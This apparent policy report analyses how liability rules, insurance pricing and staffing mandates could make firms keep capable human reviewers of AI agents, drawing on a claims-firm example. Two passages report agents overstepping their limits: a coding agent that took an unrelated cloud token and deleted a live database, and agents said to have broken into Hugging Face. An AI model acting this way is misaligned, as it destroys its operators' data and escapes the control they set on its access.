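Under strict liability, the firm with $12 million keeps no experts. Keeping two would reduce the loss from $30 million to $14 million, but either loss would bankrupt the firm, so the experts would save it nothing. The firm also has too strong an incentive to use agents, since they cost it $1.2 million a year in expected damages while doing $3 million of harm.

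Negligence works better here because a firm that meets the standard avoids liability entirely instead of just reducing it. The firm chooses between paying $800,000 in salaries and facing $1.2 million in expected damages, so it keeps four experts. With these figures, strict liability fails if the firm has less than $15.5 million, while negligence fails only if it has less than $8 million.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort but no money, whereas salaries reduce what is left to pay victims. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. That doesn't happen for the claims firm, which still keeps no experts under strict liability and four under negligence if salaries come out of its $12 million first.

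The remedies Shavell considers all have drawbacks. Regulators could require a minimum level of assets, but a minimum of $15.5 million would shut out a $12 million firm that could easily afford the $750,000 of harm its agents cause in an average year. Courts could make a parent company pay, but this helps only if the parent has the money and can control how its subsidiary is staffed. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance restores a firm's incentive to take care only if insurers can see how much care it takes. Direct safety regulation, such as a staffing rule, works whatever a firm's assets are, but the regulator has to know how many experts are enough.

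### Harm that nobody can trace

A rich firm can also escape payment if victims can't prove what harmed them. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss is above 50 percent. Suppose the firm's agents wrongly delay payment for treatment, and 100 injured people get worse. Sixty would have got worse anyway, and nobody can tell which. For each person, the probability that the delay was to blame is 40 percent, so all 100 lose in court and the firm pays nothing. If the delay had harmed 60 of them, all 100 would win and the firm would pay too much. Shavell's survey describes an alternative, proportional liability, which courts have sometimes used. Each person would recover 40 percent of their loss, and the firm would pay the right total.

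Proportional liability doesn't help people who never sue. A policyholder whom the agents underpaid by $300 may not notice, or may decide a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. If the firm pays for only 60 percent of the harm, it keeps three experts instead of four. Courts could multiply the damages in successful cases to make up the difference, but the firm would need enough assets to pay them.

### Contracts between developers and users

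The firm that uses an agent usually buys it from another company, and their contract can determine who bears a loss. Suppose the claims firm's supplier could halve the chance of a failure by spending $300,000 a year on testing. If the claims firm has four experts on staff, the testing would prevent $375,000 of expected harm. But if the contract caps the supplier's liability at $1 million, the testing would reduce the supplier's expected liability by only $50,000. The claims firm could pay the supplier to do the testing, but it would need a way to confirm that the supplier did it.

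Putting the loss on the supplier creates the opposite problem. If the supplier promised to cover 90 percent of any loss however many experts the firm kept, the firm would keep none. Economists often recommend placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that can prevent the harm at least cost. Shavell points out that this idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Here the supplier can make failures rarer and the claims firm can make them less damaging, so both need a stake in the outcome.

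A real accident can involve even more companies. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one at PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software. In April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, hit a problem with its login credentials. It found a cloud provider's access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. PocketOS had left the token within reach, two other companies had made the agent and its model, and the cloud provider had accepted the command. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts can assign fault in such cases when they can reconstruct who planned what, and that strict liability serves victims better when that evidence is missing.

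### When the reviewer takes the blame

Blame can also fall on an employee. Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Htin's main example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

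The driver had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had given one person a long and monotonous monitoring task, which people do badly. Uber still paid the family, and employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence, so the case doesn't show that a company can avoid paying by blaming an employee. A reviewer protects the firm better if the reviewer is an outside contractor, or if a court accepts the reviewer's presence as proof that the firm was careful. The firm then saves money by hiring someone to sign off, and the victim may be left to sue a person with few assets.

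The risk of criminal charges or a damaged career also affects who will take the job. An expert who can lose a license over errors that nobody could catch in fourteen seconds will want higher pay or refuse the work. This could push firms to give reviewers more time, but it could equally leave firms with reviewers who have less to lose.

### Should courts ask whether the overseer could oversee?

To prevent this, Htin proposes in the online digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that courts find a firm negligent if it puts someone in charge of an AI system without designing the job around what people can do. Htin argues that this is needed because laws such as the EU's AI Act require a person to be present without ensuring that the person has the capacity to oversee. Reviewers might have to record their own reasoning before seeing the AI's answer, for instance, or practice on cases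 where the AI fails. Htin compares reviewers to pilots, citing a 2021 crash in Indonesia in which the crew did not monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned.

Courts should ask whether a firm's reviewers have the capacity to oversee its AI agents. Suppose a court required the claims firm to have four reviewers but didn't check what they could do. The firm could escape liability by spending $240,000 a year on four people, at $60,000 each, to click "approve." The expected harm would remain $3 million. Under Htin's test, the firm would have to show that its reviewers had the skill, time, authority and access to find a fault and limit the damage.

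The proposal is weaker on how a firm would show this. Htin would treat compliance with any widely recognized standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, and recommends a 36-question guide to designing collaboration between people and AI. A firm could answer all 36 questions well and still have reviewers who miss most errors. Results from planted errors, or from a day of settling claims without the agents, would be much better evidence, and the court would not have to judge whether a screen layout or a training course was good enough.

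Htin also argues that if an AI detects patterns that people can't see, the burden of checking its output approaches infinity, so the negligence formula can't give a useful answer. But a firm can take precautions other than having a person inspect each answer. A hospital could order a second test, compare a sample of results with patients' later outcomes, or not use the system for that purpose. If no precaution is worth its cost, the formula still gives a clear answer, which is that the firm isn't negligent and the victims bear the loss.

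Two of Htin's objections to strict liability are unconvincing. One is that it taxes innovation by making developers pay for rare harms they could not foresee. The "tax" equals the harm, so it discourages only uses whose harm exceeds their benefit to the developer. That is a drawback if much of the benefit goes to others, but otherwise it is the purpose of the rule. The other objection is that strict liability suits fixed products better than AI systems that change after release. This applies to a test of whether the product was defective on the day of sale, but not to a rule that makes the user of an agent pay for the harm it causes.

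The judgment-proof problem is a better argument for Htin's approach. In the example, for firms with between $8 million and $15.5 million in assets, a negligence rule based on capacity would produce four capable experts, while strict liability would produce none.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, and member states have until December 9 to adopt national laws. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

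The directive closes some of the gaps in liability. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume whichever of these the claimant shows is likely, and the manufacturer must then prove otherwise. Manufacturers can't limit by contract what they owe victims, and they remain responsible for faults in software updates under their control. Countries may set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, but these would not make a firm with few assets more careful.

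However, the directive would do little to change the claims firm's staffing. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data outside professional use, so a policyholder can't use it to recover money that an agent failed to pay and would have to sue under the insurance contract or national law. The directive also mainly holds the agents' manufacturer liable. The claims firm would count as a manufacturer if it had developed the agents for its own use, but not if it had bought them.

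The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal, would have made it easier to prove that negligent use of AI caused harm, including use by firms that bought their systems. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims about poor oversight therefore still depend on each country's rules on fault. Even so, courts can be strict. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users could check the information themselves.

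The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI developers. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, a company that uses an AI system would be liable only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that the company could also seek dismissal from a case if the developer was available and solvent. Under this bill, a claims firm that used its agents as intended but kept no experts would face no liability. A developer might respond by making expert review part of the intended use, so that running the agents without it could count as misuse.

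The bill also includes claims for defective design, where the victim would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible. American product liability has already moved in this direction. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that it is strict in name but has drifted toward negligence for defects in design and warnings.

Two newer proposals also focus on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

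The most relevant court case began in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability matters because negligence covers only harm that a reasonable person could have expected. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this makes negligence hard to apply to people who use agents, since an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. As failures become better known, users will find it harder to claim they could not have expected them.

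OpenAI replied that the suit targets a problem "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A firm may still be liable for a failing that is common in its industry. In 1932, Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. By the same reasoning, a court could find a claims firm negligent for keeping too few experts, even if its competitors kept no more.

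Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, alleging negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The suit is against a developer, so the case is unlikely to establish how many experts a firm needs to oversee agents it buys for its own business.

### Liability and the supply of experts

Even perfect liability would leave part of the training problem unsolved. A firm that pays for all the harm its own agents do still has no reason to consider the harm its former trainees would prevent at other firms. A victim can recover only from someone who caused the harm. If the claims firm stops training juniors today, the damage may occur ten years later at another insurer that can't find an expert during a failure. That insurer's policyholders could not show that one firm's decision, among dozens like it, caused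 their loss.

Liability can help indirectly by making experts more valuable. In the earlier training example, four years' training cost $15,000 more than the junior and the firm together gained from it. If stricter liability raised the value of the trained junior's work by about $1,850 a year, and they split it as before, the training would go ahead. But later employers would get part of the benefit for free, so firms would still train too few people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* therefore recommends wider access to simulated practice as well as liability for rare, severe harms.

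A new liability rule can double firms' demand for experts within a year, but even the first additional juniors take four years to train. Until then, firms would mostly compete for existing experts.

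## Can insurance put a price on retained expertise?

Insurance can replace the claims firm's rare, large losses with a yearly premium. If insurers charge less to firms with more experts, the claims firm can work out what each expert is worth.

Suppose the law makes the firm pay for all the harm its agents cause, and an insurer covers the whole loss. An insurer that only needs to break even charges a premium equal to the expected loss. The table compares that premium with a flat $750,000 premium.

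| Experts kept | Premium that tracks experts | Premium saved by the last expert | Firm's yearly cost, tracking premium | Firm's yearly cost, flat premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00m | n/a | $3.00m | $0.75m |
| 1 | $2.00m | $1.00m | $2.20m | $0.95m |
| 2 | $1.40m | $0.60m | $1.80m | $1.15m |
| 3 | $1.00m | $0.40m | $1.60m | $1.35m |
| 4 | $0.75m | $0.25m | $1.55m | $1.55m |
| 5 | $0.60m | $0.15m | $1.60m | $1.75m |

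With the tracking premium, the firm keeps four experts, which is the best number for society. The fourth expert costs $200,000 in pay but lowers the premium by $250,000. This saving appears in the firm's accounts every year, whether or not the agents fail.

The flat premium would be right for a firm with four experts, but the firm would keep none because keeping them would not lower its premium. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. The insurer would then expect to pay out $3 million a year and have to charge that much. The firm would pay almost twice what it would have cost to keep four experts and get credit for them in its premium.

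A premium can reflect only the harm the firm is liable for. If courts made the firm pay for 40 percent of the harm, a break-even insurer would charge 40 percent as much, and the firm would go back to two experts.

Real insurers also have to cover their own costs, so they typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of premiums in claims, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* If an insurer charges twice the expected loss, the fifth expert saves the firm $300,000 in premium, and the firm hires one more expert than is best for society. Charging the expected loss plus a fixed fee would avoid this.

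### Leaving part of the loss with the firm

An insurer that can't tell how many good experts a firm has can charge a flat premium and leave the firm to pay part of any loss. How many experts the firm keeps depends on which part it pays. If it pays 40 percent of every loss, it keeps two. If it pays the first $5 million, a deductible, it keeps none, because it would owe the full deductible even with five experts, when a failure would still cost $6 million. If the insurer pays the first $10 million and the firm pays the rest, the firm keeps three, provided it has the money to pay.

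A deductible gives the firm some reason to prevent failures. If an expert's audits cut the yearly chance of a failure from 10 to 9 percent, a $5 million deductible would cost the firm $50,000 a year less on average, which is only a quarter of the expert's pay.

### What an insurer would have to check

Headcount is the easiest thing for an insurer to check, but a firm can manipulate it without much trouble. Suppose the firm hires five people at $60,000 each to click "approve." A premium based on headcount would fall to $600,000, and the firm would pay $900,000 in salaries and premium, compared with $1.55 million for four real experts. The insurer would still expect to pay out $3 million a year.

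The insurer also needs to know what the experts can do. In the earlier example, two experts' lack of practice added $336,000 a year to the expected harm. If the premium rose by that amount, the firm would pay $200,000 a year for practice that prevented the added harm, but it would not if the premium depended only on headcount. Workload matters too, because a skilled reviewer with fourteen seconds per approval will miss most errors.

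An insurer can learn little about a firm's retained expertise from its claims record. Experts who limit the damage from failures don't make failures rarer, so a firm with no experts has the same 59 percent chance of five years without a failure as a firm with four. An insurer would learn more by having the firm switch off its agents for a day without warning and timing how long the staff take to settle the urgent claims. It could test auditors by planting errors in the work they review.

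The insurer should also ask whether the people on the firm's emergency list have promised to help anyone else. If 20 firms each name the same ten contractors, every firm looks well prepared, and only someone who compares the lists will notice the overlap.

### Why AI failures are hard to price

Even an insurer that knew everything about the firm's experts would need to know how often the agents fail, to within a few percentage points. Estimating a 10 percent failure rate to within two percentage points would take about 860 firm-years of data, such as five years of observations from 172 similar firms. The firms would have replaced their agents several times during those five years.

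Insurers do not yet put a price on retained expertise. In 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed its members about possible AI losses. Many found the questions hard to answer because they had few claims to examine and collected little information about how customers used AI. Even so, 89 percent of those who answered about professional advice thought their customers managed the risk adequately, though this figure reflects the opinions of at most 19 people. If an insurer assumes that all its customers manage the risk well, it has no reason to offer lower premiums to those that do.

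Correlated failure raises the price even when the failure rate is known. Suppose an insurer covers 20 claims firms with four experts each, so a failure costs $7.5 million per firm, and payouts average $15 million a year. If the firms fail independently, no more than five fail in about 99 years out of 100, and the insurer needs $22.5 million beyond its premiums to cover five failures. If all 20 firms use the same model and fail together, it needs $135 million. If holding this reserve costs the insurer 5 percent a year, that adds about $56,000 to each firm's annual premium in the first case and almost $340,000 in the second.

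Under those assumptions, correlated failure also makes experts more valuable. A fifth expert cuts each firm's loss by $1.5 million in the year when everything fails, so the insurer can hold less money in reserve. The expert then saves $217,500 a year in premium, just enough to be worth hiring. This applies only to experts on the firm's own staff, because a shared pool would run out.

### What insurers offer in late 2026

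Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI," and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that it is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk unit that drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code, which would include most AI agents. By August, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO exclusions, according to a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

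The ISO exclusions matter more to a manufacturer whose AI approves a batch of faulty products than to the claims firm, whose failures mostly cost people money. The claims firm would rely on professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance, where some insurers have also added AI exclusions. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence." The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that a broad exclusion could deny cover for a typo that an email program suggested and a person failed to catch.

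A fully liable firm that can pay for any failure keeps four experts even without insurance, so exclusions do not necessarily make firms careless. The risk of carelessness is greater at firms with few assets, which can leave their victims unpaid.

Cyber insurers have mostly kept covering AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are clarifying their terms more often than adding exclusions. But cyber policies usually pay after a security breach, and an agent can do great damage with access the firm deliberately gave it. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for cases where one AI model's failure affects many customers at once.

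A few companies, including Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell insurance specifically for AI risks, such as models that underperform or produce false information. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that Fortune (2025) profiled at its launch, combines insurance for agents with audits and certification. In February 2026 it announced a policy for the voice AI company ElevenLabs. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes the policy as the first for an AI agent, but this is a vendor's claim from an interview with AIUC's founder.

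Specialist cover still seems to be a small part of the market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report led by AIUC, estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in ordinary policies not designed for it, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC would benefit if businesses decided they needed specialist policies. So far, few losses seem to have led to claims. In October, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, described "very limited claim activity," as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

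### Does human review affect cover or price?

Some underwriters are starting to send firms questionnaires about staff training and the role of people in checking AI. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, describe this in their summary of a Lloyd's Market Association report on professional liability, and say that firms with strong controls are likely to get better prices and terms. They give no figure for the discount. A questionnaire is also a weak test, because a firm can describe an excellent review process that its staff have no time to follow.

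According to the same summary, a professional liability underwriter may cover a person's failure to notice an AI error, but not a loss caused by a fault in the firm's own systems or software. If the claims firm's agents underpay thousands of people with no reviewer involved, the insurer could blame the loss on a software fault and refuse to pay. If someone had approved each settlement, the firm could argue that the loss was a human mistake. The firm would then have a reason to employ people to sign off on settlements, whether or not they catch any errors.

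The payout can also depend on how an insurer counts claims. Suppose the agents underpay 5,000 policyholders by $1,000 each, and the firm's policy has a $10,000 deductible per claim. The insurer pays almost $5 million if it treats the underpayments as a single claim, but nothing if it treats them as 5,000 separate claims, because each falls below the deductible. According to Francis-Pike and colleagues' summary, such repeated errors are likely to cause disputes.

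AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for certifying AI agents, is unusually detailed but requires little human oversight. The standard's requirements appear in the company's *Response to Consultation*, which it submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Part of AIUC-1 | Status |
|---|---|
| Outside experts test the agent at least every three months | Among the standard's main requirements |
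| A written plan for failures, with named people in charge | Among the standard's main requirements |
| The system flags high-risk output for human review | Optional |
| Users can pause, stop or redirect the agent | Optional |
| A person approves sensitive actions | Supplemental |

None of the requirements specifies how many reviewers a firm needs, or calls for testing their skill or measuring how quickly the firm could do the work by hand. A claims firm could therefore have a certified agent and a written failure plan but no staff able to carry out the plan. Yet in the same submission, AIUC recommends that financial institutions track how long it takes to detect and reverse an agent's mistakes, and test whether staff can stop it. The results would be much closer to what an insurer needs to price retained expertise. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside audits and warns that relying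 on a few auditors could create false confidence.

None of these exclusions, questionnaires or standards makes human override a condition of cover or states a discount for it. Insurers may do either in private contracts. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) treats mandatory human review as something for businesses to settle in their internal AI policies, alongside negotiating for better cover.

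Insurers do not yet have the data to work out how much a customer's human reviewers reduce losses, though they evidently think human review is worth having. More than 60 percent of respondents to the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026) require it for their own AI output or decisions.

### When insurance makes firms more careful

Insurers have sometimes reduced losses in other industries despite moral hazard. Trout, who works at AIUC but received no funding from it for this research, examines when this happens. If a firm already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only make things worse or leave them unchanged. Insurers can help when something else has distorted the firm's choices, such as limited assets, a race for market share or overconfidence. Trout expects the greatest benefit for rare disasters that harm third parties, who, unlike customers,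 can't avoid a firm with a bad record.

That benefit depends partly on how closely insurers inspect the firms they cover. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums according to what the inspectors find. An insurer for claims firms could do the same with inspectors who know how to settle claims. Trout also cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average and became 30 percent safer.

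Other insurers have reduced their customers' liability without making anyone safer. Some insurers that cover employers against discrimination suits mainly coached them on avoiding lawsuits. Some cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. Trout therefore favors clear and strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal maneuvers. Under a negligence rule, an insurer might help a claims firm document its review process rather than find better reviewers.

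According to Trout, insurers do best when they specialize, cover a few large customers and have few competitors. A specialist can justify the expense of learning the business. One large policy justifies more inspection than a hundred small ones, and an insurer with few competitors keeps more of the benefit when it makes an industry safer. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, have a particularly good record because the people who pay for inspections also gain from them.

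Insurers' record on pricing is mixed. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims that year. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers suffered large losses because they had not realized they were exposed. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger even if they are unsure how likely it is, but only if they have thought of it.

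The cyber example is limited evidence that insurance would reward firms for retaining experts. Insurers made money partly by limiting or excluding coverage of catastrophic losses, and their overall profits don't show that they charged careful customers less than careless ones. That matters because a claims firm will hire a fourth expert only if its own premium falls. Trout responds that insurers can also set conditions, as cyber insurers did when they required customers to use more than a password to log in. An insurer could require claims firms to pass a yearly test without using their AI agents, even if it couldn't calculate how much each expert was worth.

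### Should cover be compulsory?

A firm with few assets won't buy insurance voluntarily. With $12 million in assets, the claims firm faces expected damages of $1.2 million a year if it has no insurance and no experts, while full cover and four experts would cost it $1.55 million. If the law required cover and the premium depended on how many experts the firm kept, it would keep four, and its victims could collect damages. The report *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory cover for some uses of AI, together with strict liability for some of the harm.

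Trout argues against a broad, shallow requirement, under which many AI developers and users would insure against a wide range of harms up to about $100 million. Insurers would compete by charging too little and waiting to see what losses came in. With so many small customers, insurers would inspect few closely. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which have little reason to challenge the parent company.

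Trout would prefer to require only a few developers of the most advanced models to insure. Each would have to carry at least $2 billion in cover against specific catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and could not buy it from its own subsidiary. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million, which would push the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they failed to agree on one, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly. Either way, a single specialized insurer would have strong reasons to study the risks before a disaster.

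This argument is plausible for a few companies that could cause enormous harm, but much of it does not apply to the thousands of firms that use their models. An insurer with $2 billion at stake can afford a team of engineers for one customer. The claims firm's worst loss is $30 million, and most firms that use agents have less at stake. Better-insured developers might make failures rarer, but that would not give a claims firm a reason to keep people who can settle claims by hand.

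One of Trout's suggestions could even do harm if governments applied it more widely. Nuclear law makes plant operators alone liable for accidents, which simplifies insurance, and Trout suggests that similar rules for AI developers could reduce premiums. If the developer of the claims firm's agents were liable for every failure, the claims firm would keep no experts, just as it would if its supplier promised to cover its losses. Trout mostly analyzes accidents that only one party can prevent, but both the developer and the claims firm can help prevent these failures.

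A broad requirement could work better for claims firms than Trout expects if insurers had to run a standard test in which each firm works for a day without agents. This test costs far less than investigating how an advanced model might fail, and its results are easy to compare between firms. It would reveal less about whether auditors miss errors that come to light only years later. By then the firm may have changed insurers or closed, and a premium based on past claims would change too late to affect its staffing.

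A specialist insurer could also pay for some of the expertise that individual firms neglect. In the earlier example, 20 firms with independent failures saved society about $6 million a year by sharing ten outside experts. An insurer that covered all 20 in full would receive that saving through lower claims, so it would have good reason to pay for the pool. It would also benefit when an expert trained at one firm moved to another. A mutual would have the same incentives and less reason to overcharge its members. But if its members all used the same model, it would need outside insurers to help pay when they all failed at once.

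## What have existing staffing rules achieved?

A government can also order firms to keep enough experts, but it then has to decide how many are enough. Most AI laws require human oversight without specifying how much. Older rules for laboratories, hospitals and railroads set specific numbers, and researchers have tried to measure what some of those rules achieved.

### AI laws that require oversight but set no number

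Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. These requirements cover most of oversight capacity, but they include time only as part of "support."

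The Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers in just one case. When an AI system identifies someone remotely, for instance by matching a face on camera to a watchlist, at least two qualified people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not limit how many matches they may confirm in an hour.

Firms originally had to comply with most of these duties from August 2026, but amendments delaying them were in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. They may not apply to the claims firm at all, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling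 property claims.

Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the oversight duty to an expert group that the European Commission set up. The group saw oversight as one safeguard among several, so intensive testing could make up for less supervision. That is sensible for errors that tests can find, but testing before release can't replace the people needed to settle claims by hand during an outage. Griesel and Matschak, writing about drafts of the Act, also found it unclear how firms could meet the demanding oversight requirements with systems meant to save money by deciding on their own.

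American states have taken a more piecemeal approach. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) reviews their laws and bills, which mostly cover one sector at a time. In 2026 Washington passed a law that will require a physician to review any algorithmic decision to deny a healthcare benefit. Texas went further in 2025 and prohibited using algorithms to deny such benefits. Virginia requires only some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, and in Kentucky, whether a public agency needs human review depends on the risk and the use. Under some bills, a business does not have to disclose that it used AI if a person reviews the document, so a quick glance could be enough to avoid disclosure.

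Some newer bills try to make human review more than a formality. A California bill on hiring, firing and promotion would require the reviewer to gather independent evidence about the worker instead of relying on the algorithm's recommendation. A second California bill would let people who work on critical infrastructure overrule an AI model freely. An earlier version would also have protected reviewers' time by banning performance targets that push workers to accept the model's recommendations, but legislators dropped that clause.

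A review requirement can achieve little without a limit on workload, as a case from before these laws shows. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the requests as not matching the company's rules, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Many states already required a doctor's review before an insurer rejected a claim on medical grounds. Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and that the reporting was misleading.

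At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for those two months. Either could satisfy a law that requires "physician review", unless a regulator or court decides that a one-second review doesn't count.

### One remote operator for three robotaxis

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow fully driverless taxis to operate with remote safety officers if the city approves, but require at least one officer for every three vehicles. Self-driving buses must have someone on board. The officers must have training, be able to take control in an emergency, and retrain when the driving software changes. Local authorities may set stricter rules.

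The guidelines are still a trial version, and their American translators had found no final version by October 2025. But cities still use the ratio. Jiangmen's rules, which took effect in September 2026, require at least one officer per three vehicles, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules. Shanghai's rules for tests and demonstrations, in force since October 30, start at one officer per vehicle, but companies can apply to go as low as one per three. China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems will take effect on July 1, 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). It deals mainly with how manufacturers design and test their systems, so it doesn't make the staffing rules redundant.

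Operators elsewhere manage with far fewer people. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote agents on duty for roughly 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Wong's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. Its agents advise the cars but don't drive them, so their job is narrower than the one in the Chinese guidelines. Yet remote staff at the Chinese company Pony.ai don't steer, brake or accelerate either. They suggest a route around a closed road, or call a passenger who hasn't fastened a seat belt.

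One agent per 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day. But if every car in a fleet stopped at once and each took an agent ten minutes to deal with, the work would take more than seven hours at that ratio, compared with half an hour at one agent per three cars.

Something like this happened in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once, some of them on elevated roads. Fortune (2026) reported that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. A journalist quoted by Carscoops said one passenger needed 30 minutes to reach a customer representative. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide, though some cities have since resumed issuing them.

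More remote officers could have reassured passengers sooner, but they can't move a car that no longer responds, so somebody has to go to it. Shanghai's new rules therefore require a company to send staff to a stalled driverless car within 15 minutes. A consultation draft, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, had allowed two hours. The ratio sets only how many people a company must employ. For recovery, the deadline is probably the better rule, because a company can't meet it with people who lack the means to help.

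There seems to be no study of whether the Chinese ratio has made robotaxis safer. Such a study would be difficult, because cities that require more officers may also have roads that are harder to drive on or less experienced companies.

### A hundred slides a day

The closest precedent for a limit on auditing comes from cancer screening. Screeners look for early signs of cervical cancer by examining smears of cells under a microscope. Most smears are normal and abnormal cells can be few, so a tired or rushed screener can easily miss them. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some American laboratories were paying screeners by the slide and letting them read far more slides than they could examine properly. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

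Under the resulting regulations, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50. The limit applies to a person's total across all laboratories. The regulations also describe 100 as a maximum and not a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and review it every six months.

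Laboratories must also have a more senior person rescreen at least 10 percent of the slides that screeners have called normal, including some chosen at random and some from high-risk patients. This protects few patients directly, because a random 10 percent sample will contain only about ten of every 100 slides that a screener wrongly passes. It mainly helps laboratories identify screeners who miss too much. Since 2005, screeners have also had to pass a yearly test on slides with known answers. A claims firm's auditors could be tested similarly with planted errors.

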